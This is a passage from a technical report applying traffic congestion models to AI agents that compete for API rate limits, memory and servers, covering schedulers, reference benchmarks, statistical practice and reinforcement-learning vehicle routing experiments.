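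Outcomes can be much worse than the equilibrium. If all 60 agents send their requests at exactly 9:00, the average answer takes three minutes and is three minutes late, for a total of 540. This is a coordination failure, and software that starts jobs on the hour makes it more likely. Small finds it odd that most versions of the model give all commuters the same preferred arrival time, which Vickrey did not do. The assumption is more plausible for scheduled jobs.

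A simulation in which agents learn when to send their requests may never settle at the equilibrium value of 144. In *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026) prove that the equilibrium is unstable under a broad class of learning rules, in which travellers keep their order and each moves to a time that suits them better. They had expected the differences between travellers to make it stable. Real rush hours are fairly steady from day to day, so something in these models is wrong, but it's unclear what. Calculating the equilibrium from the formula is therefore safer than waiting for the agents to find it.

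### Eleven coding agents on one key

*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on 15 April 2026 in which 11 coding agents were started at once to write scripts demonstrating security flaws. They shared one API key, the password that identifies a customer to the provider, and reached Anthropic's service through a single proxy, a program that relays requests.

Three of the 11 failed. Two lost their connection, and one received an error that usually means a relay got no valid reply from the server behind it. Each had used about 45,000 tokens by then, so the team lost about 135,000 tokens and 15 minutes. The other eight finished because their requests happened to come at different times.

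Agyemang and colleagues conclude that the service had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn, and that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented every failure. That is plausible, but they report no run that confirms it. None of the three errors was a rate-limit refusal, so the proxy may have been the overloaded part.

Their remedy is HiveMind, a proxy that schedules requests much as an operating system schedules programs. It limits how many requests run at once, five by default for Anthropic, and makes the others wait. It also counts the requests and tokens from the past minute, reads the remaining allowance from the provider's replies, and pauses agents when little is left.

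HiveMind raises its limit on simultaneous requests by half a request at each step while average latency stays below a target, and halves the limit when latency exceeds the target or an error comes back. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, slows senders down in the same way. If at least half of the recent requests have failed, HiveMind refuses all requests for ten seconds, then sends a single one to see whether the service has recovered.

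HiveMind warns each agent at 85% of its token budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. Urgent tasks go first, then those that need fewer tokens, then older ones, and no task starts until the tasks it depends on are finished. When a request fails, HiveMind retries it after a delay that doubles each time and includes a random part, so the agent gets a slow answer instead of an error.

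The team ran most of its tests on a mock server, a program that imitates a provider's limits and errors.

| Simulated agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 (replay of the April incident) | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
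| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's official software libraries automatically resend many refused requests. Without scheduling, the replay also lost 73% of its agents, compared with 27% in the real incident. The mock limits of 20 to 60 requests a minute are far below Anthropic's current standard limits, which range from 1,000 to 13,000 depending on the model and the customer.

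The team also ran an ablation, repeating the replay with some of HiveMind's functions switched off to see which ones mattered. With everything on, no agent failed. Switching off either the limit on simultaneous requests or the count of recent use made no difference. One agent failed without the adjustment for latency, and seven failed without resending. With only the limit on simultaneous requests, nine failed, compared with eight without HiveMind.

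The complete system lost two agents in the main test of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two may be chance. Resending has a much larger effect. Agyemang and colleagues argue that one central program should handle the resending, because agents that each retry on their own will collide again. This makes sense, but the ablation doesn't include agents that retry on their own.

The team also ran ten agents against each of two real model servers on local machines. No agent failed in the reported runs, with or without HiveMind, because these servers queue excess requests, much as roads queue excess cars.

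### Seventy-five tasks on one small machine

Agents can also compete for resources on the computer where they run their tools. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 programming tasks and found that memory runs out long before processor time does. A machine with 128 GB of memory has room for only 32 to 64 agents at their peaks, and together they then use less than 36% of its processor. The peaks are also brief. In the most extreme task, an agent averaged 264 MB but used 4,060 MB for a second or two.

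Reserving peak memory for every agent therefore wastes most of it, and reserving less risks a crash. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) staggers the agents' commands to try to avoid both problems. Each agent states how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a command will need, and ToolSched queues the command until the machine has room to run it.

ToolSched treats memory as a hard limit and starts a command only if the amount the agent estimated is free. Processor time and disk traffic are soft limits. The commands' combined demand may exceed them, because this only slows the commands down. The agents' memory estimates were off by 420 MB on average. ToolSched reduced the average error to 43 MB by using the errors in earlier estimates to correct new ones.

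Before each command, ToolSched saves a checkpoint of the agent's files. If memory runs out, ToolSched stops the command that has most exceeded its stated need for the time it has been running. It later runs that command again, restoring the files first if necessary. An agent that understates its needs may start sooner, but its command is also the most likely to be stopped.

Zou and colleagues compared three ways of running 75 tasks on a computer with only 4 GB of memory. The first had no scheduling, so all the tasks ran at once. Fixed reservation set aside each task's peak demand for its whole run.

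| | Tasks completed | Time | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduling | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 |
| Fixed reservation | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 |
| Staggered execution | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 |

Staggering finished every task in less than half the time that reservation took. Zou and colleagues have not yet published statistics from repeated runs, so the small difference in time between staggering and no scheduling may be due to chance. The 11 lost tasks and the doubled time under reservation are harder to attribute to chance.

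In both HiveMind and ToolSched, a central program decides the timing, so the agents are closer to the system optimum in Vickrey's model than to the user equilibrium. Because the agents had no say in the schedule, the experiments measure the benefit of a good schedule but not the times that agents would choose for themselves.

### What to change in the road model

A car that reaches a full road waits, but a service can refuse a request. Anthropic gives each customer an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. When requests use it up, the service returns an error instead of queuing the next request. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one per second, so a burst can fail even if the minute's total is below 60.

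The closest thing in traffic to a refused request is a full car park, where drivers have to look for a space elsewhere. To model refusal, a modeller can replace the queue with a gate that admits requests up to the limit, and give rejected agents a rule for whether to wait, try elsewhere or give up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates servers this way, with rejected jobs having to try again before a deadline. The time step must be short enough to show bursts of requests. The ordinary road queue still suits services that hold requests until they can process them, such as Anthropic's batch service.

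Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's use can grow. The ceiling is the customer's highest recent use plus a fixed step, and it falls after a period of low use. Drivers, by contrast, don't get more road capacity by having driven more in the past. Researchers who model this rule should test whether agents send unnecessary requests to keep their ceiling high.

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone. Suppose a server handles ten requests a minute and normally receives eight, but a surge has left 40 in the queue. Without retries, the queue clears in 20 minutes. Now suppose each agent gives up after a minute and sends its request once more, while the server still processes the abandoned copy. With 40 requests queued, the wait is four minutes, so every request is sent twice. The server then receives 16 a minute, and the queue grows by six a minute. By the time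 an answer is ready, no agent is waiting for it. The queue will shrink only if new demand falls below five a minute, although the server kept up with eight before the surge.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a test of a language-model server in which retries after eight seconds raised the load by 35%. Some providers also penalise retries. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that failed requests count towards the rate limit.

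To reproduce this, the road model has to add another vehicle to the queue whenever an agent retries, and count only the answers that some agent still needs. The delay before a retry belongs in the agent's decision rule. *FailureAtlas* (2026) includes a simulation of 100 agents that switch at once to a provider with a limit of 15 requests a minute. Even if their requests were perfectly spaced, serving them all would take almost seven minutes. If the agents all retry at the same fixed interval, their requests keep arriving together, which is why providers recommend a delay that grows with each retry and includes a random amount.

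A surge can also reduce a server's capacity. Language-model servers keep the text of running conversations in a cache, and when too many conversations compete for space, the server has to process the same text again. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) shows that this repeated work can keep a server slow after a burst, and that suspending running work ends the slowdown more reliably than turning away new requests. *Hypercongestion in downtown metropolis* (Fosgerau and Small, 2012) models this kind of capacity loss in traffic, using a bottleneck whose capacity falls when the queue gets long, as happens in crowded city centres.

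Unlike a late driver, who still arrives, an agent that fails may lose all its work. According to Agyemang and colleagues, one coding session can involve dozens of requests, each of which depends on the answer to the last. If a session has 30 requests and each has a 1% chance of failing permanently, about a quarter of sessions fail. The road model therefore needs trips with many stages and a rule that sends a failed agent back to the start or to its last checkpoint, with the repeated stages counted as new traffic. Where checkpoints are possible, they add little delay. ToolSched's added an average of 0.054 seconds to a command, and it had to restore only nine times in 1,946 commands.

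Memory and processor time need separate limits. In MATSim, a road's limit on outflow can represent the limit on processor time, and its limit on space can represent the limit on memory. But a car stays the same size, while an agent's memory needs can jump as it runs. The modeller therefore has to let vehicles grow on the road and remove one when they no longer fit.

The last change is to let the number of agents grow, because a user can start more within seconds, whereas most road models start with a fixed population. 宇航猿 (2026), in *GitHub，被AI 打穿了*, attributes a surge in activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to AI agents. In one week of early 2026, the site recorded 275 million commits, or saved changes, compared with about a billion in all of 2025. Campbell (2026) reports in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that by August, commits had doubled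 again within four months and a new peak in traffic had contributed to an outage. In the bottleneck model, total cost grows with the square of the number of users, so doubling the agents from 60 to 120 would raise it from 144 to 576.

Users may also gain by running more agents. Suppose five users have one agent each, and a service divides ten requests a minute equally among the agents. Each user gets two requests. If one user starts five more agents, that user gets six requests and the others get one each. If all five users do this, each gets two requests a minute again, but the 25 extra agents take up memory.

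Providers prevent some of this by setting limits for each organisation. But colleagues then share a limit, as OpenAI's *Error codes* points out, and can still crowd each other out. The road model should therefore treat users and agents separately, with users deciding how many agents to run and the model adding up costs for each user. A single user who runs all 60 agents in the bottleneck example bears the whole cost of 144 and has good reason to space out the requests, while 60 separate users each bear only their own 2.4.

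## Working out reference values and measures before a run

If 50 simulated agents share two roads and their trips average 64 minutes, a researcher can judge whether they did well only by comparing that average with what the same agents would achieve if they coordinated perfectly, settled at an equilibrium or chose roads by coin toss. In a simple model, the researcher can calculate these reference values before running any agents.

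The four reference values are the system optimum, the user equilibrium, random choice and the independent-choice benchmark. In random choice, each agent picks every option with equal probability. The independent-choice benchmark is the best expected result when every agent draws its choice separately from the same probabilities. It matters most for copies of one model that read the same prompt and can't communicate, because they have no information about which copy should take which option.

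### Two identical roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, use a game in which N drivers choose between two identical roads every morning. A road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so it takes 60 minutes with half the drivers and 100 with all of them. If a share p takes one road, the average travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)².

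The optimum is therefore an even split, at 60 minutes. This is also an equilibrium, because with 50 drivers, anyone who leaves a 25:25 split becomes the 26th driver on the other road and needs 61.6 minutes. Unlike Pigou's roads, this game contains no social dilemma, so a population that does much worse than 60 minutes has failed to coordinate.

If every driver tosses a coin, p varies around 1/2 with a variance of 1/(4N), and the expected travel time is 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 60.8 minutes for 50 drivers and 62 for 20. No other shared probability gives a lower expected time, so coin-tossing is also the benchmark for independent choice here. It is an equilibrium of a kind, because a driver who knows that all the others are tossing coins has no reason to prefer either road.

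The average time for a group of 50 coin-flippers varies from round to round, but over 55 rounds it will fall between about 60.5 and 61.1 minutes in 95% of runs. An average of 64 minutes is close to the optimum but still clearly worse than chance.

The researcher can test whether a split is an equilibrium by moving one driver to the other road and recalculating that driver's travel time. At 47:3, a driver on the crowded road needs 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If that driver alone switched, the other road would have four drivers and the trip would take 26.4 minutes. Because the driver would save time by switching, 47:3 is not an equilibrium, even if the population stays there.

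A test for equilibrium has to count the driver who switches as part of the traffic on the new road. With five drivers split 3:2, the trip takes 68 minutes on the busier road and 52 on the other. A driver who switches to the faster road makes the split 2:3 and still needs 68 minutes, so 3:2 is an equilibrium. Comparing only the current times would wrongly suggest that the driver could save 16 minutes. This mistake hardly matters with thousands of commuters, but it can matter with a handful of AI agents.

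### Steady bias and variation between rounds

Two populations can have the same average travel time for different reasons. Let f be the share of drivers who choose the road that had less traffic the day before. One road then carries f of the drivers and the other 1 − f, so f can replace p in the formula. Averaging over the rounds of a run gives

average travel time = 60 + 160 · [(mean of f − 1/2)² + variance of f].

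The squared term is the loss from a steady bias towards or away from the emptier road, and the variance is the loss from responding differently from one round to the next.

Suppose 80% of drivers take yesterday's emptier road every day. Then f is always 0.8 and the average is 74.4 minutes, with all 14.4 extra minutes due to bias. In another population, 80% take it one day and 20% the next. The average is again 74.4 minutes, but the mean of f is 1/2, so all the extra time comes from variation. A message that made the emptier road slightly less attractive might help the first population, but the second has no average bias to correct.

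The calculation uses f rather than the share of drivers on the north road, which can hide bias. If everyone switched roads together each day, that share would alternate between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so the resulting congestion would look like variation. With f, it shows up as bias, since everyone follows the same rule every day. The calculation excludes days after an exact tie because neither road was emptier.

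Similar reasoning raises the variation. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* gives the variance of total demand when each of N agents chooses an option with probability p and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ:

variance = N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

On the two roads, a correlation of ρ between agents' choices changes the loss from the coin-flippers' 40/N minutes to 40/N · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With 50 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the loss from 0.8 minutes to 4.7. Adding agents shrinks the loss toward zero if they choose independently, but with a correlation of 0.1 it never falls below 4 minutes.

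### Nine jobs and two servers

The roads are a special case because they are identical. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, nine agents each have one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B can process two. If a server receives more requests than it can process, a lottery decides which ones succeed. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

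| How the agents choose | Chance of choosing A | Expected jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated, seven to A and two to B | – | 8 |
| Best independent choice | 74% | 7.40 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 81% | 7.29 |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 6.37 |
| All choose A | 100% | 6 |
| All choose B | 0% | 2 |

For independent choice, m follows a binomial distribution. If each agent chooses A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs is

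Σ (m = 0 to 9) (9 choose m) · pᵐ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵐ · [min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)].

Trying different values of p gives a maximum of 7.40 at about p = 0.74. An agent that chose in proportion to capacity, with p = 6/8, would do almost exactly as well.

In the symmetric equilibrium, every agent chooses A with the same probability p, and none can gain by changing its own. Suppose k of the other eight agents choose A. An agent that joins them is one of k + 1 competing for six places, so its chance of success is min(1, 6/(k + 1)). If it chooses B instead, it is one of 9 − k competing for two places, so its chance is min(1, 2/(9 − k)). Averaged over k, the two chances are equal when p is about 0.81. Each agent then has an 81% chance of success, which gives 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 jobs on average.

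These values separate two sources of loss. Agents that can't coordinate which server each one uses lose 0.60 jobs, the difference between 8 and 7.40. Self-interest accounts for only another 0.11, because each agent ignores the one it may displace and so chooses A slightly too often. In this game, assigning agents to servers would therefore prevent much more of the loss than making them less selfish.

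Sending seven jobs to A and two to B is both optimal and an equilibrium. A 6:3 split also completes eight jobs but isn't an equilibrium, because an agent at B has a 2/3 chance of success and would have a 6/7 chance if it alone switched to A. All nine choosing A isn't an equilibrium either, because each agent has a 2/3 chance and would be certain of success if it alone switched to B. These calculations assume that agents know both capacities and how many jobs remain, but the experiment's prompts didn't state this information.

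Luck matters more here than on the roads because each group makes only one decision. Groups whose members choose independently with the best probability complete all eight jobs 54% of the time, so a perfect score from one group is weak evidence of coordination. Even the average score of 24 such groups will usually fall between about 7.1 and 7.7.

The maximum also depends on the time left. With n jobs, capacities a and b, and h remaining rounds, the servers can complete at most min(n, h(a + b)) jobs. If all agents choose A, they complete min(n, ha). The gap is two jobs in the case above, but zero if only six jobs remain or if there is a second round, because A can then finish every job before the deadline.

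Missed deadlines need a similar correction. In the full experiment, seven of the 16 jobs have finished when the last round begins, so at least one of the 16 (6.25%) must miss its deadline. If all nine agents choose A, 18.75% of the jobs miss their deadlines, but only 12.5 percentage points of that are avoidable.

### Seven agents and two slots

Some resources fail or become unsafe when too many agents use them at once, and then the frequency of overload matters more than the average delay. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource. Suppose it has two slots and each agent tries with probability 2/7, so that expected demand equals capacity. In a given round, the chance that nobody tries is 9.5%, that one agent tries 26.6%, and that two try 31.9%. The remaining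 32.1% is the chance of overload. For N agents that each try to use C slots with probability q,

P(overload) = 1 − Σ (a = 0 to C) (N choose a) · q^a · (1 − q)^(N − a).

The researcher has to calculate the chance of overload for each combination of agents and slots. If each agent independently requests a slot with probability q = C/N, the number of slots divided by the number of agents, the chance is 25.9% for three agents and one slot, but 44% for 50 agents and 25 slots. The larger system's overloads are milder, so its higher rate doesn't make it less safe. Averaged over all rounds, its demand in excess of capacity is about 6% of capacity, compared with 23% for seven agents and two slots. For this reason, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures both the frequency and the severity of overload, along with the gap between the quality of the work done and the quality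 that was feasible.

Agents can always reduce overload by trying less often. If the seven agents each try with probability 1/7, overload falls to 6.5%, but on average more than half the capacity stays idle. Agents that never try score perfectly on overload, so a report should always include unused capacity too.

Setting q = C/N is reasonable for an operator who wants to match demand to capacity, but the agents' rewards may favour a different value. In Johnson's game, an agent gains a point if it tries when there is room or holds back when there isn't, and otherwise loses one. Under those rules, the symmetric equilibrium for seven agents and two slots has each agent trying with probability 0.34, which causes overload about 45% of the time. For three agents and one slot, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* shows that even the probability that maximises the expected number of winners causes overload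 50% of the time, almost twice the 25.9% above.

The choice of reference value can change how we interpret an experiment. With four agents and two slots, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports overload in 53.8% of rounds for small language models and 72.5% for larger ones, and compares both with the 31.25% expected when q = C/N. But at the game's symmetric equilibrium, overload occurs in about 57% of rounds. The small models did no worse than self-interested agents would at that equilibrium, so only the larger models' result needs further explanation.

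### What to record

In the two-road game, Ezaki and colleagues record two measures. Imbalance is the average distance of a road's share of drivers from one half, and switching is the fraction of drivers who change roads between rounds. Neither measure is enough by itself, as these patterns for 50 drivers show.

| Pattern | Imbalance | Switching | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, nobody changes roads | 0 | 0 | 60 min |
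| Even split, everybody changes roads daily | 0 | 1 | 60 min |
| Coin-flipping | 0.056 | 0.5 | 60.8 min |
| All on one road permanently | 0.5 | 0 | 100 min |
| All on one road, changing together daily | 0.5 | 1 | 100 min |

Low switching can mean that a population has settled at the optimum or that it is stuck at the worst outcome. For servers, the equivalent record lists the requests to each server, the jobs completed and the capacity left idle.

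A measure of diversity can mislead in the same way. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* calculates diversity from the correlations between agents' choices. Three agents with an optimistic prompt scored 2.98 out of 3, yet they overloaded the system in 89% of rounds because they almost always tried to use the resource. The score didn't reflect this bias because correlations measure only the variation in agents' choices, which here came from the rare times they didn't try to use the resource.

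Labels such as "frozen" need thresholds, which the researcher should set before seeing the results. Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if imbalance is at least 0.25, switching is at most 0.20 and the same road has the majority for ten rounds in a row. Three runs with a Claude model narrowly missed this definition, with switching between 0.205 and 0.209, so it is worth publishing the measurements alongside the labels. The researcher should also decide in advance how many early rounds to ignore while the agents adjust. Ezaki and colleagues leave out the first five of 60 rounds, and Johnson leaves out the first 50 of 500.

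*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, recommends choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones even when they are unflattering. Otherwise, a researcher with five or six measures can nearly always find one that improved.

### Counting populations instead of agents

The main two-road experiment contains 118,000 decisions by language-model agents, but only ten runs in each of its four conditions. Ezaki and colleagues treat each run as a single observation. The agents in a run affect each other's travel times and respond to the same history, so if a run gets stuck on one road, the slow journeys of all 50 agents result from one event.

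Counting them separately is pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as if they were independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a network simulation in which a million data packets from one run produce a tiny margin of error, although the run tested only one set of conditions. If the outcomes of 50 agents in a run have a correlation of 0.1, the variance formula above shows that treating them as independent makes the margin of error about 2.4 times too small.

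Agents that talk to each other may also change in ways unrelated to their task. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a model private briefings about a budget and had some groups discuss it for 30 rounds. Every copy answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. On average, the answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait in groups that talked than in groups that only read the briefings.

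But copies that wrote the same amount alone showed about three-quarters of that extra shift, and the remaining difference could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that long activity changes agents than that conversation changes them. In a congestion game, the case for counting runs doesn't depend on this experiment, because the agents affect one another through the queue even if they never communicate.

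The simplest solution is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average travel time, and calculate confidence intervals across runs. Krishnamachari considers ten runs a minimum and 30 comfortable, but advises more for rare events such as the slowest 1% of requests. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) also uses 30 runs, and criticises earlier simulations with language-model agents for relying on a single run.

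Very small experiments can't produce convincing statistics, whatever the results. With three runs in each of two conditions, an exact two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10. If the runs come in matched pairs with the same starting conditions, five pairs that all differ in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063 in a sign test, and ten give 0.002.

New runs also have to vary the conditions that the result is meant to cover. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge among language-model agents, uses 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three random seeds. But each seed fixes the agents' initial opinions and the order in which they act, so the study has only three starting populations. Agreement among the 36 combinations shows that a result is consistent across those settings, but it is much weaker evidence that the result would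 hold for new populations.

Results from commercial models can also depend on the date of the run. In the server experiment, one OpenAI model chose server A in 27% to 52% of its decisions under the same condition, depending on when Ezaki and colleagues collected the responses. A researcher who tests the original system one week and a remedy the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the remedy. Running the conditions in random order, as Krishnamachari advises, reduces this risk.

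### Who bears the cost

An average can also hide an unequal outcome. If 47 drivers use one road and 3 use the other every day, the average travel time is 91 minutes. If the same three drivers always use the emptier road, they take 24.8 minutes each day and the other 47 take 95.2. If all the drivers took equal turns on the emptier road, each would average 91 minutes over a long run. The population's average travel time, total travel time and imbalance are the same in both cases, and only each driver's average over the whole run shows the difference.

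When a population contains different types of agent, the researcher should report the average travel time for each type. Ezaki and colleagues found that groups of 15 language-model agents and five people had an average travel time of 71 minutes, far shorter than the 96 minutes in groups made up only of agents. But in the mixed groups, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If those agents were travelling for clients, the people who chose for themselves would have had short journeys because those who delegated the choice had long ones.

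It also helps to check what counts as success. Johnson reports that with one slot for seven agents, some agents won 84% of rounds even though the system was overloaded in 91.5% of them. Holding back during an overload counts as a win in that game, so those agents can have used the resource successfully in at most 8.5% of rounds. For agents that need the resource to do their work, the longest time without access is a more useful measure. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three cautious agents never got a slot in 100 rounds, and because they rarely asked for one, they added little to the overload count.

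## Replacing drivers with reinforcement-learning agents

The simulated travellers described so far follow decision rules that a modeller wrote. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns its own rule by adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, such as one that is higher for shorter trips. Researchers have put such agents into traffic simulators to study what might happen when software chooses routes for many of a city's cars. Most of this work comes from one group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, so the experiments share many assumptions.

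### From commuter to learning agent

*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a package that connects learning agents to SUMO, which simulates individual vehicles. A typical experiment has four stages.

1. Simulated human drivers commute for 100 days or more, until their route choices settle.
2. A chosen share of them become automated vehicles. These accelerate and brake exactly as before, so any change in the traffic comes from their choice of routes.
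3. The automated vehicles train, often for thousands of simulated days.
4. The researchers freeze what the vehicles have learned and measure travel times over another 100 days.

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure in a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing algorithms. Each human driver has four possible routes and remembers an expected travel time for each. Every day the driver takes the route with the lowest expected time, then updates that expectation to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the latest travel time. A driver who expected 10 minutes and needed 15 will expect 11 next time.

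An automated vehicle instead sees which routes were taken by vehicles that left earlier that day. It then picks a route and receives a higher reward for a shorter trip. The training algorithm adjusts the vehicle's policy, the rule that turns what the vehicle sees into a choice. Meanwhile, the remaining human drivers' expectations stop changing, so each driver takes the same route every day and together they form fixed background traffic.

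### Learning alone or together

In independent training, each vehicle learns only from its own trips and treats the other vehicles as part of its environment. This needs little computation, but traffic conditions keep changing as the other vehicles learn. For example, a route may be fast at first because few vehicles use it, then become congested as many of them learn to prefer it.

In centralised training, a program uses information about the whole fleet's situation and choices to assess what each vehicle contributed. After training, each vehicle makes its own decisions using only what it can observe.

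URB tests two algorithms that train independently, IQL and IPPO, and two centralised ones, MAPPO and QMIX. IQL estimates the reward of each route and takes the best one, while IPPO adjusts the probability of choosing each route in small steps. MAPPO extends IPPO with a shared estimate of how well the fleet is doing. QMIX estimates the fleet's total reward by combining a separate value for each vehicle, so that a rise in one vehicle's value never lowers the total. Each vehicle can then pick its highest-valued route without working against the rest.

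### What URB found

URB includes 29 road networks, 28 from the region around Paris and one from the German city of Ingolstadt, with trips based on real travel data. The main test uses three of them, with 222 to 1,035 drivers. Human drivers learn for 200 days, then 40% of the vehicles become automated and train for 6,000 days. The table gives the average travel time in minutes from the best of three runs for each algorithm.

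| | St. Arnoult (smallest) | Provins | Ingolstadt (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers before the change | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Automated vehicles with IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| with IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| with MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| with QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| always on the shortest route | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| on random routes | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

Of the four algorithms, only QMIX beat the human average, and only on the smallest network, in two of three runs. Several algorithms did barely better than random choice. Training QMIX for 20,000 days instead of 6,000 did not improve its results. The shortest-route rule, which needs no training, sends each vehicle along the route that would be quickest if the roads were empty. It beat the human average on two networks and all four algorithms on all three.

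Even the improvement in St. Arnoult is doubtful. It is about two seconds, and Akman and colleagues compare the automated vehicles with the earlier average of all drivers, not with the same vehicles' earlier trips. The remaining human drivers averaged about 3.25 minutes whether the fleet used QMIX, the shortest routes or random routes, so their trips may always have been slightly longer than average. If so, the vehicles that became automated already had below-average times before training. The shortest-route rule's lead over the algorithms is firmer evidence, provided that the rule and the algorithms controlled the same vehicles.

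In another test, every vehicle in St. Arnoult was automated, and still no algorithm beat the shortest-route rule. This suggests that all the vehicles can take their shortest route without causing long delays, which leaves little congestion for coordination to reduce. The algorithms mostly had to discover which of four routes was quickest, and they failed at that. Ingolstadt is busier, and the shortest-route rule did worse than the humans there, as one would expect where roads fill up.

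URB can't show whether centralised training itself helps. It based rewards on the fleet's average travel time for the centralised algorithms and on each vehicle's own travel time for the independent ones, so a difference in their results could come from either the training or the reward.

### One learner succeeds and ten fail

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty more clearly in a smaller experiment, where 22 drivers choose between a short route and a longer one whose traffic has priority. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everybody takes the short route and 65.9 seconds if everybody takes the long one. Both patterns are equilibria, because a driver who switched routes alone would arrive later.

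When a single driver on the short route became automated, every algorithm tested quickly learned to stay there. When ten did, only two of the seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, settled on the short route, and only after long training. With the other five, the vehicles kept choosing each route about half the time, and the average trip for all 22 drivers rose to 67–72 seconds. Problems began with three to five automated drivers. The whole run covered 8,000 days, about 22 years of daily commuting.

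The priority rule probably explains part of this. While the vehicles are learning, some try the long route, and because traffic there has priority, they delay vehicles on the short one. The short route then looks worse to the other learners than it would if every vehicle used it.

Psarou and colleagues argue that automated vehicles could harm city traffic. They say no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough to complete the training, so vehicles would have to finish learning on real roads, where this would harm other drivers. Their experiment shows that standard algorithms become unreliable when several agents learn at once. It is weaker evidence that automated vehicles would harm city traffic, because a company whose vehicles still chose routes at random after years of training could switch them to a shortest-route rule.

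### Selfish, altruistic and malicious fleets

A designer can base a vehicle's reward on other vehicles' travel times as well as its own. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with automated vehicles that each trained independently. The reward combined the vehicle's own travel time with the average for the automated vehicles, the human drivers or everyone. The table shows how travel times changed compared with human-only traffic, averaged over three runs.

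| Fleet | What the reward favours | Automated vehicles | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Short own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Short trips for itself and the fleet | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Short own trip, long trips for humans | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | Short trips for itself and everyone | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Short trips for everyone | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
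| Malicious | Long trips for humans | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The altruistic fleet failed at its own objective, since everyone's average trip got longer. This is only weak evidence against altruism as a goal, because when 377 vehicles are all trying out routes, one vehicle's choice barely changes the general average, and the vehicle can't tell its own effect from everybody else's. The four rewards that include the vehicle's own travel time give it a clear signal through that term, which probably explains why those four fleets behaved almost identically. Penalising each vehicle for the extra delay it causes to others, as a marginal-cost toll does, would give a clearer signal than the general average.

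The selfish fleet's gain is also hard to interpret because the simulated humans choose routes partly at random. On one trip in Csömör, the three routes take 1.39, 2.08 and 3.22 minutes when empty. If the choice formula uses minutes, a typical simulated human would take the slowest route about 19% of the time even with no traffic. Akman and colleagues found that the self-interested vehicles gained by crowding onto the best routes, so part of their advantage may come from making fewer poor choices, which an ordinary navigation app could also help drivers do.

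Malicious vehicles don't always slow themselves down as much as they did in Csömör. In Akman and colleagues' example for RouteRL, 40 of 100 vehicles in part of Cologne were trained to delay the humans, and their own travel times fell.

### Q-learners that beat the equilibrium

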